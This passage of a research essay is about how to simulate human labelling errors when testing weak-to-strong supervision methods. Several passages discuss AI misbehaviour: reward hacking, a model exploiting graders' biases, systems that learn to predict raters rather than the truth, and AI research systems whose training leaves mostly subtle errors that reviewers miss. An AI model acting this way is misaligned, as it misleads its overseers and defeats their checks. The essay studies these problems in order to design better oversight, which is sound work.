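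## Which choice supports which conclusion

After these checks, the experimenter knows how well a student did under one kind of error. To conclude anything about human supervision, they also need to know whether the student would have done better or worse with human errors. The corruption doesn't have to match human error exactly, as long as the difference makes the claim harder to support.

### What makes a choice conservative

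Let $S_M(c)$ be the score, against the clean ground truth, of a student trained with method $M$ on labels with corruption $c$, and let $h$ stand for the errors that people would really make. Somebody who claims that $M$ works, meaning that it scores above some bar with human labels, needs a corruption with

$$S_M(c) \le S_M(h)$$

A corruption $c$ is conservative for this claim when it harms the tested method at least as much as real human errors $h$ would. A student that passes the threshold under $c$ would then also pass it under $h$.

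The claim that $M$ fails with human labels needs the opposite inequality, $S_M(c) \ge S_M(h)$. If a student can't reach the threshold even when the errors are milder than human ones, it won't reach it with human errors either.

For the claim that method $A$ beats method $B$, only the lead matters:

$$S_A(c) - S_B(c) \le S_A(h) - S_B(h)$$

A corruption that greatly harms both methods can still violate this condition, because it may harm $B$ much more than people's errors would.

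The same corruption can support one conclusion but not another. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the randomised copy of a paid worker's errors did less harm than the real errors, so it would have given poor evidence that the training method works but sound evidence that it fails.

A paper also needs to state what it counts as success. Li and Cai distinguish three standards: the student beats the labels it trained on, beats the best single supervisor, or matches a student trained on clean labels. They prove that none of these implies another, so reporting only that a method "works" leaves unclear which standard it met.

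PGR can mislead as a measure of how harsh a corruption is, because its baseline, the supervisor's accuracy, falls as the error rate rises. Suppose the strong ceiling is 90%. With 20% of labels wrong, the supervisor scores 80%, and a student that scores 84% has a PGR of 4/10 = 0.4. With 40% wrong, the supervisor scores 60%, and the same student might fall to 78%, which raises its PGR to 18/30 = 0.6 even though the corruption did more harm. An experimenter who raises the error rate to make a test harsher should compare the student's scores rather than PGR.

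| Claim | Suitable corruption | If the result fits the claim | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The method works with human labels | At least as harmful to the method as people's errors | It probably works with people's labels | Little follows, because people's errors may be milder |
| The method fails with human labels | No more harmful to the method than people's errors | It probably fails with people's labels | Little follows, because people's errors may be harsher |
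| Method A beats method B | Several kinds that cover the errors people might make | If A led under every kind, it probably leads with people's labels | The ranking depends on the errors |
| The method finds wrong labels | At least as hard to detect as people's errors | It probably finds people's errors too | Little follows, because people's errors may be easier to find |
| The student averages out chance errors | Random flips | It does, at that error rate and with that much data | There is too little data, the student memorises, or the code has a bug |

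The flips in the last row don't represent anything, so the claim doesn't depend on any assumption about people. It is also the narrowest claim in the table.

Nobody can measure $S_M(h)$ on a task beyond human ability, so the experimenter has to argue that a corruption is conservative. The best evidence comes from tasks that have both human labels and clean answers, but it is weaker the less those tasks resemble the target task.

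### No kind of error is always the harshest

The comparisons described earlier produced conflicting rankings of which kinds of error are harsher, and a study of medical images found both orders within one set of experiments. Without a fixed order, an experimenter can't simply use the harshest kind to show that a method works and the mildest to show that it fails.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, trained image networks on labels from BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with text, plus a small number of expert labels. They also made sets with random flips at the same nominal error rate. These are the results with 100 expert labels:

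| Images | Nominal error rate | AUC, BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC, random flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lymph-node tissue, with or without cancer | 27.2% | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions, 8 diagnoses | 20.5% | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 labels | 28.3% | 0.619 | 0.575 |

The order reverses on the X-rays because most of the findings are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 X-rays show a finding. Flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 143 of those 200 correctly marked, but also marks about 2,770 X-rays that don't show the finding. BiomedCLIP classified each X-ray only as normal or abnormal, and Xu and colleagues copied that result to all the labels. This keeps some information, because an abnormal X-ray is more likely than a normal one to show any given finding. But the copied result was misleading for the label "no finding", which applies to normal X-rays. With 50 expert labels and 50,000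 from BiomedCLIP, the network's AUC on that label was 0.284, far worse than guessing.

(The match between error rates is loose for the X-rays. The 28.3% appears to be how often the normal-or-abnormal verdict was wrong, which isn't the error rate on each of the 15 labels.)

Random errors can also do more harm than systematic ones when the labels are ratings. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports experiments with reward models trained on graded judgements. Shifting the ratings systematically made little difference to performance on clean data, while random errors did more damage as they became more frequent. A judge who rates every answer one step too high still ranks the better answer first, but a random error can reverse the order.

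A weaker labeller can also do less harm than a stronger one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tried to suppress reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) in an 8-billion-parameter model. Replacing training labels with those of a weaker model raised the average reduction in reward hacking from 19.5% to 39.0%, while labels from a stronger model lowered it from 24.9% to 2.4%. The evidence is weak because the starting figures of 19.5% and 24.9% both come from runs with no replaced labels and should have been about the same.

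Li and Cai show why an order may not exist even in theory. They describe two worlds that can't be distinguished using unlabelled data. In one, the best training labels are a mix of 5/8 from one supervisor and 3/8 from another, and in the other these proportions are reversed.

### An example in which the winner changes

This invented example compares two methods for training the same model on the 10,000 science questions with proposed answers. Method A is plain fine-tuning. Method B first has a program rewrite every answer in a neutral tone, which hides how confident the writer sounded but loses some useful detail. In each row, 20% of the labels are wrong.

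| Kind of error | Method A | Method B | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random flips | 88% | 86% | A by 2 points |
| Two-sided tone rule | 81% | 86% | B by 5 points |
| Common misconceptions | 82% | 80% | A by 2 points |

A paper that tested only random flips would recommend method A. As in the earlier example, rewriting answers to remove their tone turns the tone rule's errors into random noise, so method B scores the same as it does with random flips. Rewriting doesn't help with misconceptions, because they concern an answer's claims rather than its tone.

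Which method is better depends on how often human judges go by tone. Every row is correct, but averaging them wouldn't settle the question, because the average depends on how many rows of each kind the experimenter included. If the scores changed in proportion to the mix of random and tone errors, the two methods would tie when about 29% of the errors followed tone. Real scores rarely change so evenly, but the calculation shows why a pilot study with people should measure the share of errors that follow tone.

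Burns and colleagues concluded from their six sets of labels that the performance of methods, like that of student models, depends critically on the structure of the errors. A ranking of methods tested with one kind of error therefore supports conclusions only about that kind until someone repeats the comparison with others.

### Reporting the worst result over a family of errors

Since no single corruption is safe for every student and task, the experimenter can choose a family $C$ of plausible ones and report the lowest score:

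$$\min_{c \in C} S_M(c)$$

If a method works with every corruption in a family, that supports the claim that it would work with people's errors, provided those errors would do no more harm than the most harmful corruption tested. This is still an assumption, but it is weaker than assuming that one particular corruption is harsh enough.

For the science questions, a reasonable family of corruptions might contain random flips, labels from two different weak models, a common misconception, and a preference for confident answers. The experimenter should have a reason to think people might err in each of these ways, and should settle the list before seeing any results. Otherwise it is too easy to dismiss a corruption as unrealistic because it produced a bad score.

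The family should vary how consistently people apply a bias as well as how many labels are wrong. In the earlier example with the tone rule, the student did worst when the judge accepted most, but not all, of the confident wrong answers, so including only the extremes of the bias would have missed the worst case.

The lowest score is also partly due to bad luck. Suppose six kinds of error are equally harmful, runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the experimenter averages three runs of each. On average, the lowest of the six averages will be about 2.2 points below the true score. Repeating the worst case with new random seeds removes this bias.

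Whether to include unrestricted adversarial errors depends on the claim. No method can guarantee a positive PGR against them, so adding them to the family would make every method fail. The most harmful arrangement of wrong labels that real people have given is a better upper limit on harm.

The report should still give every score, not just the minimum. In the example with two methods, A's worst score is 81% and B's is 80%. Without the row on misconceptions, B's worst score would be 86%, and B would look much safer than A.

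### What robustness to random noise shows

People who disagree about the risks of training AI systems on human feedback also disagree about what the noise experiments mean. In a fictional dialogue by Zack M. Davis, an optimist points out that image networks can learn to read digits from data with twenty random labels for every clean one. The optimist concludes that biased human ratings might slightly reduce performance but shouldn't lead to disaster.

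Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, holds that human raters' errors are regular, predictable and possible to describe briefly. In his view, a model that learns perfectly from human feedback will learn these errors as part of what people reward, and maximising that reward will lead a system to the cases where people are wrong.

The digit experiment is weak evidence about human raters because its errors are random. Of 21 labels for one kind of digit, one is certainly correct and twenty are random. On average, each of the ten digits gets two of the random labels, so the correct digit has three labels and each wrong digit has two. The correct digit is still the most common label, although 18 of the 21 are wrong. If raters all tended to misread that kind of digit as a 7, all twenty of those labels could be 7s, and the most common label would be wrong.

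The optimist's second argument doesn't depend on random noise. A language model gets most of its abilities from predicting text, and training on human feedback then changes it only slightly, especially with a penalty for moving far from the original model. It may therefore answer questions using what it learned about the world from text, without ever modelling the person who grades it.

The pessimistic view is that modelling the grader is easy. For example, a picture might show a note that offers the rater $100 to label the picture "apple". A system that describes pictures would call it a note, while a system that predicts raters might call it an apple. The two systems agree on nearly all ordinary pictures, so labels for those pictures barely distinguish them. Pretraining on human writing could make the second system easier to learn, because that writing is full of information about what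 persuades people.

The disagreement is about which of these systems ordinary training produces, and random flips can't reveal that because they give the student no rater to model. The existing evidence is mixed. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of a small model's errors, which favours the optimist, but when the prompt contained the supervisor's verdict, students copied it and PGR collapsed. A model that had read about graders' biases also came to exploit some that its training had never rewarded, though its makers had designed it to do so. Neither study used ordinary training on human labels. A more direct test would keep the error rate fixed, use human-like errors, and compare students that differ in how much they know about the people who make those errors.

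### Oversight that expects wrong answers

Some researchers try to design oversight that would still work if people were systematically wrong. One proposal is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge answers smaller questions that the argument depends on. Asking more questions helps if the judge's errors are random, but if they are systematic, the debate has to reach its conclusion through questions that the judge gets right.

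Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from the assumption that people are wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of questions, but nobody knows which ones. He then changes the rules of the debate:

1. One AI system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule that rejects some questions, up to a share $\varepsilon$ of all the questions people might face.
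3. Whenever the debate reaches a rejected question, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice still wins, her argument doesn't depend on any set of answers that small. If the debaters have unlimited ability, she can win exactly when such an argument exists. Irving is less sure about debaters with limited ability, who could only allow for sets of errors they can describe efficiently.

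The share $\varepsilon$ also depends on which questions are included. People might be wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, while the debaters, trained to win, choose half of their questions from that 1%. The judge would then be wrong half the time. Irving notes that researchers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. Seed data has the same problem, because an error rate measured on ordinary questions may be far too low for the questions on which the student will need supervision.

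In a comment on Irving's post, the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could set $\varepsilon$ when many questions have no known answers to check people against. He also doubted that many arguments would survive. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and the judge can answer that question for any program. The answers relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob can reject them all.

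Irving suggested two ways to set $\varepsilon$. Where more effort produces better answers, researchers can compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams given more time. Otherwise, they can raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. He conceded that the second option "isn't amazing".

The first option, a comparison with experts, misses the mistakes that both groups share, as the panels of raters do. The second option finds the largest $\varepsilon$ that the system can tolerate, but people may get a larger share of answers wrong than that.

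An experimenter who corrupts seed data faces Dai's question when choosing an error rate. They can report a tolerance without claiming to know the answer. For example, the student might stay above 85% under every kind of error in the family until 25% of the labels are wrong. Readers who expect people to get 10% of the questions wrong and readers who expect 40% can then draw different conclusions from the same result.

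### Errors that have passed review

The errors people make may also change as AI systems learn what people approve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-authored, considers AI systems that do safety research for human reviewers. Training on human approval favours work that looks correct, so the remaining errors should concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

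Review alone can have a strong effect of this kind. Suppose a system's work contains 950 ordinary errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the ordinary errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. About 48 ordinary errors and 45 subtle ones remain, so the subtle share grows from 5% to nearly half. If the system then trains on the reviewers' verdicts, it learns to avoid the ordinary errors but gets much less training against the subtle ones.

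This is an argument about what should happen, and the invented numbers don't show how strong the effect is in practice. If it is right, though, a fixed set of human mistakes from an ordinary labelling task is probably too mild. The experimenter could build a harsher set for the science questions as follows:

1. Have a language model write wrong answers and arguments for them.
2. Show these to human reviewers, or to a model that imitates them, and keep the ones they accept.
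3. Have the first model revise the rejected ones and try again, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Put the accepted wrong answers into the seed data with the label "true".

Comparing this set with the first model's unselected errors, at the same error rate, would show how much harm the selection does.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also predicts that AI errors will be more correlated than people's, because copies of a model share weights and training data. Ten reviews by copies of one model may therefore be worth little more than one, as with the panel of raters who share misconceptions.

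For research on such problems, it recommends tasks that have known answers but are hard for the people supervising them. Examples are tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, and research projects that finished after a model's training cutoff, so their results aren't in its training data. Non-experts' labels on expert tasks would be especially useful as seed data, because they contain real errors made by people who lack the needed expertise.

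### The cost of too much pessimism

A test harsher than reality makes a success more convincing, but it also rejects methods that would have worked. Suppose a laboratory has 20 candidate methods, of which 5 would work with human labels. A harsh test might pass 1 of those 5 and none of the others. A milder test might pass 4 of the 5, along with 3 that don't work. The harsh test is better for deciding which methods to rely on, but using it alone would end work on four good methods, so the milder test is better for deciding which to study further.

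There is also evidence that a model trained on labels with systematic errors keeps much of its information about the right answers. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe with clean labels to read the right answers from a language model's activations, and it reached 72% accuracy on a group of language tasks. The same kind of probe reached 78% when they first fine-tuned the model on a weak model's labels, and 82% when they first fine-tuned it on clean labels. Training on partly wrong labels made the right answers easier to read from the model, although the probe still needs clean labels.

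In the study of medical images, whether BiomedCLIP's labels helped depended on how many expert labels the network already had. On the lymph-node images, Xu and colleagues found that adding 50,000 BiomedCLIP labels raised AUC from 0.579 to 0.846 when there were only 10 expert labels, but lowered it from 0.970 to 0.874 when there were 5,000. Systematically wrong labels can therefore improve results substantially when there are almost no expert labels.

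People may also be able to leave out the questions they are likely to get wrong. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct labels for easy questions only, and the large models often did well on the full range of language questions. The results were weaker in chess, where training on easy puzzles improved the average score, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

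How pessimistic to be is partly an empirical question. Burns and colleagues recommend listing an experiment's assumptions and then doing a *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing those assumptions and checking whether the result holds. They describe their own comparison of error types as only an initial step. In a seed-data experiment, the assumptions would include the kind of error, the error rate, the student's size and pretraining, the number of clean labels, and whether the labels are hard or soft. Changing one at a time shows which ones the result depends on, though some effects appear only when several change together. For instance, a method that fails only when the student has no clean labels needs a different fix from one that fails whenever the supervisor prefers confident answers.

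Another suggested check is whether results stay qualitatively similar when third-graders supervise a strong model. For most experiments, a few hundred labels from non-experts would be a cheaper version of this check. If the student does worse with those labels than with an equal number from the worst corruption in the simulated family, the family was too mild, and the method needs to be tested on a harsher one before claiming that it works.
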